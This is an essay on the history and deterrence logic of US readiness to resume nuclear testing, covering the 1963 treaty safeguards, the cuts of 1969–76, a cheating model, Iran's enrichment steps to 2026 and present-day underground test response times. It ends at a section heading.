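Eclipse flights were good practice for measuring a nuclear test. An eclipse happens at a time known to the second and cannot be repeated, so the aircraft has to be in the right place with every instrument running. The flights kept the measuring crews in practice and gave them results to publish, but they did not involve arming a nuclear device, predicting fallout or clearing ships from a danger zone. Other specialists had to find other ways to practise. The Atomic Energy Commission planned to use the programme's radiation-measuring equipment to monitor food and groundwater at Bikini, a former test site. It also lent its experts on water waves to Cannikin, a very large underground test in Alaska.

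Underground testing kept weapon designers busy, but it required different skills from atmospheric testing. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, DASA's teams in Nevada learned to mine tunnels, run long airless pipes from the device to the objects under test, and close the pipes with fast gates before debris arrived. An engineer could learn a great deal about nuclear effects in ten years of this work without, perhaps, learning how to launch a rocket from an atoll.

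### How quickly skills fade

Officials who wanted to keep people in practice usually cited the moratorium of 1958–61. The State Department's *Paper Prepared by the Special Coordination Committee Working Group on Nuclear Testing*, from the Carter administration, attributes a long delay in developmental testing to the decline of the weapons programme in those years. According to the paper, the United States tested a stockpiled weapon within weeks of the Soviet resumption but needed well over a year before it could conduct a significant developmental test. This is hard to reconcile with the Pacific series that began in April 1962, which included many tests of new designs. The working group may have counted only designs that the laboratories began after the moratorium. If so, the delay includes ordinary design time, and lost skills do not explain all of it.

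Clearer evidence comes from elsewhere in the nuclear weapons programme. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a 2009 report on safeguards, quotes an official who oversaw the refurbishment of the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. He described the "considerable effort" needed to restore the process for making Fogbank, a material in the original warhead. The report also cites a 2004 finding that almost no trained scientists were left working on seismographic instruments, which help detect underground tests.

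In both cases, the written knowledge was less of a problem than the lack of people who had done the work. A state can store drawings for decades, but when technicians retire it loses their judgement about how to respond to a reading that looks wrong. Exercises preserve some of this judgement because younger staff work alongside older ones. In the readiness programme, exercises also showed whether the promised response time was achievable.

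### From two months to fourteen

The response time lengthened partly because the planned tests became more ambitious. In 1965 the capability covered bombs dropped from aircraft and some missile launches. By October 1968 the AEC and the Pentagon had a new plan, the National Nuclear Test Readiness Program, which put more emphasis on high-altitude explosions.

| Date | Time after the order | What it applied to |
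|---|---|---|
| 1963 target | 2 months | Weapons already in the stockpile |
| 1963 target | 3 months | New designs |
| 1963 target | 6 months | Effects of explosions |
| 1965 capability | 2 months | Airdrops and some missile launches |
| 1968 plan | 2 to 24 months | The whole series, from first to last event |
| 1970 expectation | 5–6 months | Early tests of new devices |
| 1970 expectation | 12–14 months | High-altitude tests for the Spartan missile |

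Spartan was a long-range interceptor meant to destroy incoming Soviet warheads above the atmosphere with radiation from a nuclear explosion. To test it realistically, the United States would have had to explode a warhead at high altitude and measure the effects on nearby objects. Such tests had caused the most trouble in 1962, and some of the instruments for the new ones did not yet exist. The 1968 plan also included tests of water waves, cratering, ship damage and electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy from a nuclear explosion that can disable electronics over a huge area.

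The 24 months in that plan are the length of the programme, not its response time. Even so, the response times expected in 1970 were roughly double the Joint Chiefs' 1963 targets for comparable tests. Ten years after dropping its 12-month standard for Eniwetok, the Defense Department expected to need at least 12 months for Spartan. The United States had moved faster in the emergency that produced Safeguard C, successfully exploding a device 250 miles above Johnston in July 1962, only ten months after the Soviet Union resumed testing. But the planned tests were harder than those of 1962. Peacetime planners also count on normal budgets and working hours, so the actual response in a crisis might have been faster than 12 months.

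### What readiness cost

The Congressional Research Service calls it costly to stay ready to test promptly, but gives no figure. A yearly total is hard to reconstruct because the work was divided across several budgets and some of the money also served other purposes. For a sense of scale, the AEC had spent $8.6 million a year on Eniwetok alone. Its budget rose by $94.6 million after the treaty, but that increase also had to pay for more underground tests, so its first-year spending on readiness must have been well below that amount. The Pentagon's share would be additional.

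Some later savings in the readiness budget also came from transferring work to other organisations, so they did not always reduce total government spending. When the AEC gave up running the Kauai range, Sandia took over both the work and the cost. The Air Force took over Johnston, where it had its own anti-satellite missile programme.

### The cuts of October 1969

In October 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and the Pentagon jointly decided to cut the programme's funding and accept a longer response time. The official testimony that the AEC quotes attributes the decision to both technical reasons and budget pressure. It is unusually frank about the drawback, which would be "primarily in terms of time".

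The agencies handed over their sites. The Air Force would run Johnston Atoll at the lowest practical level of maintenance, and other agencies would borrow the buildings in Hawaii. The AEC kept a right of re-entry and planned to move back in if ordered to test. This saved on upkeep, but before a test the tenants, who by 1970 included the Post Office, would have to move out, and someone would have to check equipment that had stood idle in salt air. On Johnston, crews had already removed the rocket launchers from their pads and put them in controlled storage.

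The AEC stopped maintaining its stock of sampling rockets on Kauai, although the range stayed open for occasional launches. A few rockets a year can keep a range crew in practice but cannot support a test series, and a manufacturer would need time to deliver more.

Flying the NC-135s less would save fuel and maintenance, but it would delay a return to testing. Crews would need retraining, and technicians would have to find faults that regular flights would have revealed earlier.

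Engineers would develop new instruments only as prototypes, and the government would order working sets once it had decided to test. This probably saved a good deal, because a high-altitude test uses many instruments and stored ones gradually go out of date, while engineers could keep improving a prototype. But the working sets would now have to be built, calibrated and installed after the order, which could take many months for complicated equipment.

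The agencies also cut contractor support by about half, keeping a minimum of key people. New staff would need security clearances and training, and the few experienced people left would have to train them while preparing the tests. Finally, the agencies ended the joint exercises, which may have been the cut that did most to make the true response time uncertain. Crews had practised the two-month response expected until 1968, but nobody planned to check the 5–6 months estimated for 1970.

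By September 1970 the AEC had disposed of most of its vehicles, workshop equipment and construction machinery in the Pacific, and it expected to buy or borrow most of what it would need if testing resumed.

These delays can overlap, since a factory can build instruments while a crew cleans out a hangar. The slowest item therefore determines when the first test can take place. If the instruments take a year, paying for a bomber crew that can leave in two months is wasteful unless the government also wants some simple early tests. This helps explain why the cuts came together. Once planners had given priority to high-altitude tests that would take a long time to prepare, a fast response from everyone else was worth less.

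The officials also expected the whole series to take longer, and warned that new questions might come up during it and require further tests. Response time does not measure these delays, but in a race to learn about missile defence, the date of the last useful test might matter more than the date of the first.

The decision still preserved more capability than the rundown before 1961 had. A planning group at the contractor Holmes & Narver kept the site plans, the drawings and a list comparing what a test series would need with what the government still owned. In April 1970 the Deputy Secretary of Defense told DASA to keep developing the instruments that would take longest to produce, which was a sensible use of scarce money. He also told it to prepare a Thor missile launch from Johnston, which would give a temporary task force some practice.

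### From a prompt capability to a basic one

The government cut the programme severely in 1974, as officials came to believe that the United States would not resume atmospheric testing. The Air Force then withdrew its support. Some accounts say the programme ended in 1975, which is a fair date for the end of the organised effort to keep crews and aircraft ready. The NC-135s left service as test aircraft in 1976, although Los Alamos scientists flew eclipse missions in 1979 and 1980.

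The policy continued after the programme ended. According to the Congressional Research Service, President Ford redefined Safeguard C in January 1976 as maintaining "the basic capability to resume nuclear testing in the atmosphere" if national security required it. The new wording dropped "promptly" and the phrase about a Soviet abrogation of the treaty, which had made the safeguard a response to violation. A Soviet violation could still have justified a test, but the government no longer promised to be ready to test at short notice.

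The Congressional Research Service gives three reasons for the change: underground testing had made atmospheric tests less important, atmospheric tests would probably have been unpopular, and prompt readiness was expensive. Cuts to missile defence may have been a fourth reason. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their anti-missile systems severely, and in early 1976 the United States shut down its only site with Spartan missiles. These changes removed much of the purpose of the most demanding tests in the readiness plan.

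The Joint Chiefs of Staff did not protest much when the government dismantled the readiness programme. Their *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980) records, in an entry for July 1977, their fifteenth status report on the safeguards, which covered July 1975 to September 1976. They judged support for Safeguard C adequate, and support for underground testing and the laboratories only marginally adequate. The standard for Safeguard C was easy to meet, because Ford had lowered it halfway through the period to a "basic capability" with no deadline. The chiefs were also far more worried about a comprehensive ban that would stop underground tests, so they had reason to focus their complaints on the laboratories.

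In September 1984 the Energy Department, which had inherited the AEC's weapon work, agreed with the Pentagon to keep Johnston Atoll available for atmospheric tests. They planned to run research programmes so that some staff would still know how to test, and to hold other experiments at Johnston and in Hawaii to keep the facilities available. The reasoning was the same as for the eclipse flights, but the effort had much less support.

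In 1990 the Senate attached a new version of the safeguard to two treaties limiting underground explosions. It called for a basic capability to resume any tests that treaties prohibited, if the United States were no longer bound by them. In 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Congress legally ended the 1963 hedge by barring any funding for a capability to test in the atmosphere. The legislators who settled the final text agreed that the country no longer needed that capability, and Congress has shown little interest in restoring it. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a defence bill the House passed that December kept a ban on atmospheric nuclear testing, even though President Trump had announced that nuclear tests would resume.

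### Neglect or a sensible reduction

The yearly value of a short response time is roughly the chance that the other side resumes testing that year, multiplied by the harm a slower response would cause. If either falls, a government should spend less on readiness.

By 1971, a Soviet return to atmospheric testing would clearly have done the United States less harm than in 1963, when nobody knew how much underground tests could do. That year Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for nuclear matters, credited underground tests since 1963 with making new American missiles far more effective against defended targets. In the airless pipes described by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, engineers could expose missile parts to much the same radiation they would meet in space. The main exception was electromagnetic pulse. Underground tests could not reproduce it on the scale of the high-altitude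 explosion of July 1962, which affected streetlights in Honolulu, more than 800 miles away. Atmospheric tests would therefore still have taught the Soviet Union something that the United States could not learn in Nevada.

It is less certain that the chance of a Soviet resumption had fallen by 1969. The Soviet Union had kept the treaty for six years, and talks on limiting strategic arms began the month after the October decision. But the Joint Chiefs had feared a sudden exit after a quiet period, and six years of compliance were little evidence against that danger. The Soviet Union had also gone nearly three years without a test before it resumed in September 1961. By 1976 it had kept the treaty for twice as long and underground testing served both sides well, so the case for a smaller hedge was much stronger than in 1969.

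On balance the reduction looks justified, although budget pressure probably brought it about sooner than the evidence alone would have. The 1969 decision was better than the 1960 rundown because officials stated the longer response times and kept what would be hardest to rebuild. Its worst feature was ending the exercises, since even a small one every few years would have shown whether testing could actually resume within six months.

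A more serious problem is that Ford could weaken a condition of the 1963 bargain by changing its wording. Kennedy had promised readiness to win senators' votes, but he did so in a letter, which does not bind later presidents. According to the Congressional Research Service, when the Senate considered the comprehensive test ban in 1999, Senator Joseph Biden argued that President Clinton's safeguards were only statements of policy, and that the Senate should write them into its resolution of approval so that future presidents would have to keep them. The Senate accepted an amendment to do this without objection but then rejected the treaty, so the binding version never took effect.

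## How readiness is meant to deter cheating

The Soviet Union observed the ban on atmospheric tests while American crews rehearsed a return to testing, and continued to observe it after 1976, when the United States no longer promised a prompt response. A government content to test underground would have complied whether or not anyone was ready to respond to a violation, so we cannot tell from the Soviet record whether readiness deterred cheating. The case for deterrence is based mainly on reasoning about what a would-be cheater expects to happen.

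Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), treated arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies. No police force stands behind such cooperation, so each side has to give the other a reason to comply. In a 1962 article, "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament", Schelling argued that states would go on deterring each other even after giving up their weapons, because they would still be able to rearm. A readiness hedge applies this idea to a single restricted activity. It should deter a cheater who believes four things:

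1. The other side will notice the violation.
2. The other side can resume the restricted activity soon enough to matter.
3. It will choose to do so.
4. The renewed competition will leave the cheater worse off than compliance would have.

### Noticing the violation

In *Arms inspection*, Finkelstein (1962) counted deterrence among the purposes of inspection, because a state that fears detection and reprisals has less reason to cheat. The United States was already spending heavily on detection. Its largest arms control research project, the Defense Department's Project Vela, studied ways to monitor a nuclear test ban and had a budget of $60 million in one year, according to Finkelstein.

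But a cheater can choose violations that are hard to see. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned in July 1963 that any violation that was not flagrant would probably always leave some ambiguity. They thought that if the Soviet Union used every opportunity to test in secret, it could make progress that the United States could not match in missile defence, anti-submarine warfare and very small battlefield weapons.

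To learn that much, however, the Soviet Union would have needed many tests, and each one would have been another chance to get caught. If the chance of detecting any single test is s, and the tests are independent, the chance of detecting at least one of n tests is

1 − (1 − s)^n

If s is 0.3, a single test has a 30 per cent chance of being detected, and there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one test in a series of five will be detected. The second figure assumes that each detection is independent. It is probably too high, because a method that hides one test from American instruments will probably hide the next one too.

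Detection is also easier when the restricted activity looks unlike anything the treaty permits. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, a study of how states deal with treaty violations, contrasts nuclear testing with biological weapons. The line between testing and not testing is fairly clear, but the ban on biological weapons allows defensive work, which outsiders can find hard to distinguish from offensive work.

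### Resuming in time

The length of the cheater's head start, H, depends on how quickly the other side gets through several stages:

H = D + C + max(N, R)

D is the time from the start of the violation to its detection, and C is the time the other side takes to decide what to do. N is the notice period and R is the response time. The formula uses only the longer of N and R because a state can usually prepare while its notice is running. If a treaty also banned preparations, the state couldn't start them until the notice expired, and the last term would be N + R.

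Suppose a government takes two months to detect a violation and one month to decide how to respond, and the treaty requires three months' notice. If its response time is three months, the violator's head start is six months. Paying to cut the response time to two months doesn't reduce the head start, because the government's crews would be ready a month before they may lawfully act.

The faster response helps only if the government immediately suspends the treaty because of the breach. N is then zero, and the head start falls to five months. The two-month target in Safeguard C therefore made sense only together with Kennedy's claim that the United States could resume testing "forthwith" after a Soviet violation.

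A sceptic can point out that readiness shortens R, while most of the delay may lie in D and C. NIPP (2021), an American defence policy think tank, drew lessons from four cases of undisputed violation, in which the dealings between violator and enforcer lasted for years. The cases may not be typical, because long ones suited NIPP's aim of following how each side changed its behaviour. Still, if a government argues for three years about a violation, it hardly matters whether its test crews need two months or six.

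Readiness does better under the formula when the breakout is open, because D is zero and the government has less to argue about. A government can also start preparing before it decides, as Kennedy did in the winter of 1961–62. C and R then overlap, and the formula overstates the head start. Even so, the American atmospheric tests began nearly eight months after the Soviet ones.

### Choosing to resume

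Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, questioned whether an injured government would have the will to respond to a violation in "After Detection—What?", a January 1961 article about the proposed test ban. According to Roberts, Iklé expected a cheater to plan for the response as carefully as for concealment, and to look for ways to discourage or absorb it. The injured government might make this easier by deciding that its other long-term policies were more important to protect than an agreement already broken.

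In July 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff cited the American reaction to evidence of Soviet atmospheric tests the month before as an example of the trouble to expect in responding to violations. No treaty was in force that June, so the United States had no breach to punish, but the chiefs evidently did not take the episode as a sign that a later response would be firm.

Readiness can make it easier to decide to resume the restricted activity. A president who first has to find money, recall scientists and negotiate for the use of an island has many opportunities to drop the idea, whereas one with trained crews waiting only has to give the order. The violation has also removed the option of a working treaty. If the injured government does nothing, it may be the only side still complying, which it may dislike even more than renewed competition.

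This reply is convincing for large violations. When a violation is small, a country loses little by continuing to comply alone, while resuming may be just as politically difficult as before, and more equipment does not change that. A law requiring the president to resume would make the threat more believable, but it would also apply if the evidence turned out to be wrong.

### Leaving the cheater worse off

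In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Iklé (1960) distinguished several consequences a detected cheater might face. World opinion might turn against it, and the injured country might respond politically. The injured country might also take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, or go further.

Resuming a restricted activity is mainly a restorative measure, and Iklé expected such measures to deter weakly. In his 1961 article, he summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because a cheater who gets caught ends up roughly where it would have been without a treaty, while one who escapes detection gains.

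Iklé thought that punishment would deter better. In Roberts' account, he expected a violation to change how the injured state saw the violator, leading the injured state to give up on negotiated restraint and spend more on its armed forces. The violator might then end up weaker in the long run, despite any early gains. To make this threat credible, a country would have to show that it was willing to increase defence spending and risk sharper military competition.

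Instruments stored on an atoll add little to that kind of threat, which depends on the country's economy and its voters' patience. A readiness hedge mostly ensures that the country can take the first step quickly. This seriously limits the deterrence argument, and the debate over Safeguard C, which focused on preparation times and facilities, largely overlooked the problem.

Some cheaters may not fear competition. A government might break a treaty because it expects to win an open race, or it might have signed only to slow its rival down. Looking back over the four decades after Iklé's article, Roberts concludes that some states do make arms control commitments intending to break them. Readiness can limit the damage such a state does, but is unlikely to deter it. Readiness is more likely to deter a government that wants to escape its own limits but values the limits on its rival, because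 it would lose those if the treaty collapsed.

### What a cheater can expect to gain

A simple model brings these considerations together. If compliance counts as zero, the cheater's expected gain is

(1 − p)V + p(aH − L)

Here *p* is the chance of detection and *V* is the gain if the violation is never detected. If the other side detects it, the cheater gains *a* for each month of its head start and loses *L* from the renewed competition. Cheating is worthwhile when the total is positive. The model and the numbers that follow are only illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for a real treaty.

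Let V be 10, a be 1 and L be 6. With an 80 per cent chance of detection and a head start of eight months, the undetected case contributes 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the detected case contributes 0.8 × (8 − 6) = 1.6. The expected gain is 3.6, so cheating pays. Shorter head starts change the answer, but so does poorer detection:

| Chance of detection | Head start | Expected gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|
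| 0.8 | 8 months | +3.6 |
| 0.8 | 3 months | −0.4 |
| 0.8 | 2 months | −1.2 |
| 0.6 | 2 months | +1.6 |

At an 80 per cent chance of detection, the cheater breaks even with a head start of 3.5 months. At 60 per cent, cheating would be worthwhile even if the other side resumed on the day the violation began. With these values of V and L, even an instant response deters cheating only if the chance of detection exceeds 62.5 per cent.

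Monitoring can therefore be a better investment than faster crews. If the chance of detection is 80 per cent and the cheater has a three-month head start, shortening the head start to two months lowers the cheater's expected gain by 0.8, while raising the chance of detection to 90 per cent lowers it by 1.3. Other numbers could reverse this ranking, but a government takes a considerable risk if it pays for standby crews and neglects its sensors.

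The model also shows why Iklé wanted punishment. If L is zero, neither part of the formula can be negative, so the cheater never expects to lose, no matter how quickly the other side resumes.

Doubt that the other side will respond weakens deterrence in the same way as poor detection. If a violation that is detected but goes unanswered benefits the cheater as much as an undetected one, p must be multiplied by the chance of a response. If the cheater sees a one-in-four chance that the other government will not respond, 0.8 becomes 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and cheating is worthwhile again even with a two-month head start.

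An open breakout involves no concealment, so p is 1 and the gain is aH − L. With the same numbers, the gain is positive only if the head start is longer than six months. Readiness is most useful here, because a government can more easily promise to resume within six months than to catch a hidden test.

### Where the model fails

In the term aH, each month of head start is equally valuable, and the cheater's advantage stops growing once the other state resumes. These assumptions can fail when two states are racing to build a decisive weapon, because the first to finish may be able to force the other to stop. Even a one-month lead could then settle the contest, and the slower state would never get to impose the loss L. A hedge helps in such a race only if it lets the slower state overtake the violator before the violator finishes. Otherwise the slower state would need some way to stop the violation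 directly.

Some violations, at the other extreme, are too small to justify giving up the treaty. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted where the United States and the Soviet Union could build certain large radars. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that the Soviet Union violated the treaty with a radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, and later corrected the violation. American intelligence spotted the radar in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout. The treaty also limited Soviet missile defences, and those limits mattered more to the United States than one badly placed radar.

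The Krasnoyarsk case shows that a state can sometimes get a violation corrected without resuming restricted activity, though the correction took most of a decade and a change of Soviet leadership. It also suggests that a patient cheater could commit a series of violations, each too small to provoke a response. The Joint Chiefs of Staff anticipated part of this problem in 1963, when they warned that the United States might have to prove both that a violation had occurred and that it affected U.S. security.

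The model also has only two players. In a treaty with many parties, a violation may threaten some of them and hardly affect the rest, so a government that wants to punish the violator may find few partners. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had only a limited political interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and that East Asian states cared little about Iraq.

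Resumption can turn compliant parties against the state that resumes. If the United States had answered a Soviet violation with atmospheric tests, some of the fallout would have landed on countries that had kept the treaty. Those countries would also have worried that a third state might test too. The formula leaves out their losses, and their objections would make resumption less likely.

### Iran's return to restricted enrichment

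Iran resumed a restricted activity in stages after the United States had abandoned an agreement, so its experience can help test whether resumption makes the departing party worse off. Detection was not an issue because the United States left openly.

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent uranium-235, a level suitable for power-station fuel, and stockpile no more than 300 kilograms. Nuclear weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal, although international inspectors had found that Iran was keeping its main commitments. American sanctions returned later that year.

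Iran waited exactly a year, until 8 May 2019, when President Hassan Rouhani gave the remaining parties 60 days to restore Iran's oil sales and banking links and announced that Iran would otherwise exceed the limits step by step. Iranian officials cited a passage in the deal that allowed Iran to stop carrying out its commitments if sanctions returned. They said they would reverse the steps once Iran received the promised economic benefits. Iran was trying to recover those benefits and hoped above all that the Europeans would provide them.

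| Date | Iran's step | Limit in the 2015 deal |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Stockpile above 300 kg and enrichment to about 4.5% | 300 kg and 3.67% |
| September 2019 | End of limits on centrifuge research | Restricted work on advanced models |
| November 2019 | Enrichment at the underground Fordow plant | None at Fordow for 15 years |
| January 2020 | End of limits on the number of centrifuges | 5,060 enriching at Natanz |
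| January 2021 | Enrichment to 20% | 3.67% |
| April 2021 | Enrichment to 60% | 3.67% |

Iran needed very little time to respond, because the deal had allowed it to keep enriching at a low level, so its plants were running and their staff were in practice. Once the 60 days were up, it exceeded 3.67 per cent almost immediately. But by then fourteen months had passed since the American announcement, and Iran had spent nearly all of them waiting to see whether the Europeans would make up for the lost trade. In the head-start formula, almost all of the delay was C.

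The first steps achieved little. Britain, France and Germany had set up a channel for trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction, and American sanctions stayed in place. Indirect talks with the Biden administration opened in April 2021 and failed to restore the deal. By then Iran's motives were mixed. Its parliament had ordered enrichment to 20 per cent after the assassination of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, and enrichment to 60 per cent began days after sabotage at the Natanz plant. So these later steps are a poor test of whether gradually resuming restricted activity can bring a party back to a deal it has left.

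Iran's resumption of restricted work did leave the United States worse off on the issue the deal covered. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) puts Iran's last known stock of highly enriched uranium at 440.9 kilograms, and the deal had allowed none. But Washington could also use military force instead of tolerating this or returning to the agreement. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities for 12 days. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the campaign destroyed or badly damaged every Iranian enrichment plant except one at Isfahan, which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have never seen.

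Iran also lost the support of the European governments it had hoped to win over. Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the deal and objected as Iran moved further from the deal's limits. In September 2025 they brought back the United Nations sanctions that the deal had lifted.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and their first strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). In June the United States and Iran reached a preliminary agreement. Under its terms, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions*, 2026). The dilution would take place in Iran under IAEA supervision, and the parties had 60 days to negotiate a permanent agreement (Today.Az, *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs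 to economic revival*, 2026). Fighting resumed after 15 days, according to the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi.

By late November 2026 the talks had stalled. The United States wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its stockpile and never resume enrichment, according to an Al Arabiya report cited in Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile*. Iran was willing to discuss its uranium enriched to 60 per cent but refused to send it abroad. Earlier that month, *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026) had cited another Al Arabiya report that Washington would accept Iranian enrichment up to 3.67 per cent. If that unconfirmed report was right, the negotiators were considering the same ceiling as in 2015.

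Nobody outside Iran knows how much of its capacity to resume has survived. Inspectors cannot verify where the enriched uranium is or what state it is in. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, saw no sign in October that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities.

Iran's resumption hurt the United States, which had left the deal, but it almost certainly hurt Iran more. The model ends when the injured side resumes, whereas the United States could still respond with sanctions and bombs. Iran's enrichment may not have been the only reason for the attacks, since Israel had opposed the programme long before 2019. Nobody can know whether Iran would have avoided war by staying within the limits.

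The comparison with nuclear testing is also loose. Iran was creating a new danger to bargain for sanctions relief. It was not catching up with a rival that had resumed an activity restricted for both, because the deal had not restricted American enrichment. In 1963, neither superpower could have bombed the other's test sites without risking nuclear war. A weaker state lacks that protection, and the plants that let Iran resume within days were also the targets its enemies most wanted to destroy.

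## When the violation is disputed: nuclear testing since 1992

The United States conducted its last nuclear test underground in Nevada on 23 September 1992. In October 2025 President Trump ordered the government to start testing again because, he said, other countries were doing so. In February 2026 his officials accused China of conducting a secret nuclear explosion in June 2020. China denies it, and there is too little public evidence to settle the matter.

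The Soviet Union in 1961 and Iran in 2019 both announced that they were resuming restricted activity, so the facts were not in dispute. The dispute over China is a harder case for a readiness hedge, because having drills and crews ready does not help a government establish what happened under a Chinese test site.

### A ban that is not in force

The pause in US nuclear testing that began under George H. W. Bush became standing policy under Bill Clinton, and in 1996 the United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). Article I, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". This includes underground tests, which the 1963 treaty had allowed.

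The treaty's limit is zero nuclear yield. Scientists may blow up small amounts of plutonium with chemical explosives if no chain reaction follows, and NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) describes the Nevada tunnels where Americans do this. A supercritical experiment would violate the treaty because it releases nuclear energy, however little, as VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, explains.

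The treaty takes effect only once 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), the United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia, the ninth, withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. In the meantime, the major nuclear powers rely on voluntary moratoria.

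In August 1995, Clinton attached six safeguards to his support for the ban. Four updated the 1963 set, replacing underground tests with simulation and laboratory experiments. The readiness safeguard again required only a basic capability to resume testing. The two additions were better intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes and a willingness to withdraw from the treaty if the government could no longer vouch for a weapon essential to deterrence.

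The willingness to withdraw reflects a change in the purpose of readiness. In 1963 officials worried about Soviet tests, but by 1995 they worried at least as much that an ageing American warhead might develop a fault that only a test could resolve. Such a fault rarely needs a response within two months.

A US president who wants an underground test today does not have to give notice under the CTBT or prove that anyone has broken it. International law normally obliges a signatory not to defeat a treaty's purpose before ratification, but a state can end that duty by making clear that it will not join. The first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification, though it is arguable whether that ended the duty. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation preparing to enforce the treaty, maintains in Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) that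 every signatory has accepted the treaty's purpose. In practice, the law is the smallest obstacle to resuming tests, and an accusation against China matters mainly for political reasons.

### How long an underground test would take

After 1992 a presidential directive required the Energy Department to be able to conduct a nuclear test within two to three years. In 2002 Bush administration officials suggested cutting this to 18 months, according to *An Estimate of Sandia Resources for Underground Nuclear Weapons Effects Testing* (Bomber and Zeuch, 2003), which describes the motive for the renewed interest as "vague".

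The 18-month goal did not last. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the arsenal, gave several response times in its stockpile plan for fiscal year 2018. The time for a fully instrumented test was again two to three years.

| Source of the figure | Response time | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential directive after 1992 | 2–3 years | Tests of a weapon's design and performance |
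| Bush administration proposal, 2002 | 18 months | The same |
| NNSA plan for 2018 | 6–10 months | A simple test, with waivers |
| NNSA plan for 2018 | 24–36 months | A fully instrumented test of an existing weapon |
| NNSA plan for 2018 | 60 months | A test to develop a new capability |
| Sandia study, 2003 | Up to 5.5 years | Experiments on the effects of weapons |

To test a weapon's performance, crews lower it down a deep vertical shaft with instruments that must send their readings up cables in the instant before the explosion destroys them. The crews must also seal the shaft so that no radioactive gas escapes. Preparing the diagnostics, finding people who can run them and getting safety approval are more likely to delay a test than drilling is, because Nevada still has some unused shafts.

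The shortest estimate of the time needed to resume testing assumes that the government waives some of its rules. A president who wanted to test quickly could do that, but a test with few instruments would mostly demonstrate resolve. The laboratories would learn much less about whatever had worried them than they would from a full test.

### What Sandia would need

The official response times cover tests of the weapons themselves, but Sandia had mainly worked on effects tests, with equipment placed in airless pipes in the Nevada tunnels. When officials began to discuss an 18-month response time, Sandia's managers asked what it would take to resume this work. A briefing slide in the study lists "perceived potential for additional funding" as part of the background.

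Bomber and Zeuch assembled panels of people who had done such tests. From a longer list, the experts chose five experiments that Sandia might want to run:

- operating the units that arm, fuze and fire a warhead during and after exposure to radiation;
- measuring the electrical surges that radiation causes in cables and in the cavities of a warhead's re-entry body;
- checking the performance of neutron generators, which help start the chain reaction;
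- testing shielding materials;
- exposing explosive components to radiation.

All five together would cost between $76 million and $84 million, including 164 to 174 person-years of work. About $22 million would be a one-time investment in computers, recording equipment and buildings. Work on the shielding experiment would have to start 5.5 years before the test, because manufacturers would need to revive old processes. Some analysis would continue for two years after the test, but most of the work would take place between 3.5 years before it and six months after it.

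These sums cover only Sandia's own experiments. Bomber and Zeuch assumed that someone else would supply the tunnel, the pipe and the nuclear device, but the device was a serious problem. An effects test needs a device with predictable radiation so that experimenters know what the equipment was exposed to. The weapon laboratories might still have drawings of the old devices but apparently no longer had the tooling to build them. A new device would need at least one test of its own before it could be used in an effects test.

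Officials maintained that enough instruments were in storage for a typical test, which records about 2,500 to 3,000 signals. Many participants at a November 2001 meeting doubted this because manufacturers no longer supported much of the equipment and nobody had fully checked it since the early to mid-1990s.

Bomber and Zeuch considered the loss of staff the greatest threat. Sandia had counted workers as experienced only after they had served on at least three tests, and much of what they knew had never been written down. Half of those who worked on the last effects test, in 1992, had left, and half of the rest could retire within five years. Bomber and Zeuch thought Sandia might still manage a test in that time with veterans as mentors, but that afterwards it would essentially be "starting over". By that estimate, Sandia would have had to start over for any test since about 2008.

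A laboratory that wants test funding has reason to stress how much it has lost. Still, the cost estimate looks realistic, because it matches what Sandia used to spend per test. The study also records that at the 2001 meeting, none of the three weapon laboratories had an urgent need for an effects test, and a senior Pentagon official doubted that there would ever be a separate one again. Letting the skill go was probably reasonable at the time. But none of the official response times in the table covers effects tests, and a president who heard "two to three years" could easily assume that the figure applied to every kind of test.

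### Trump's order and the charge against China

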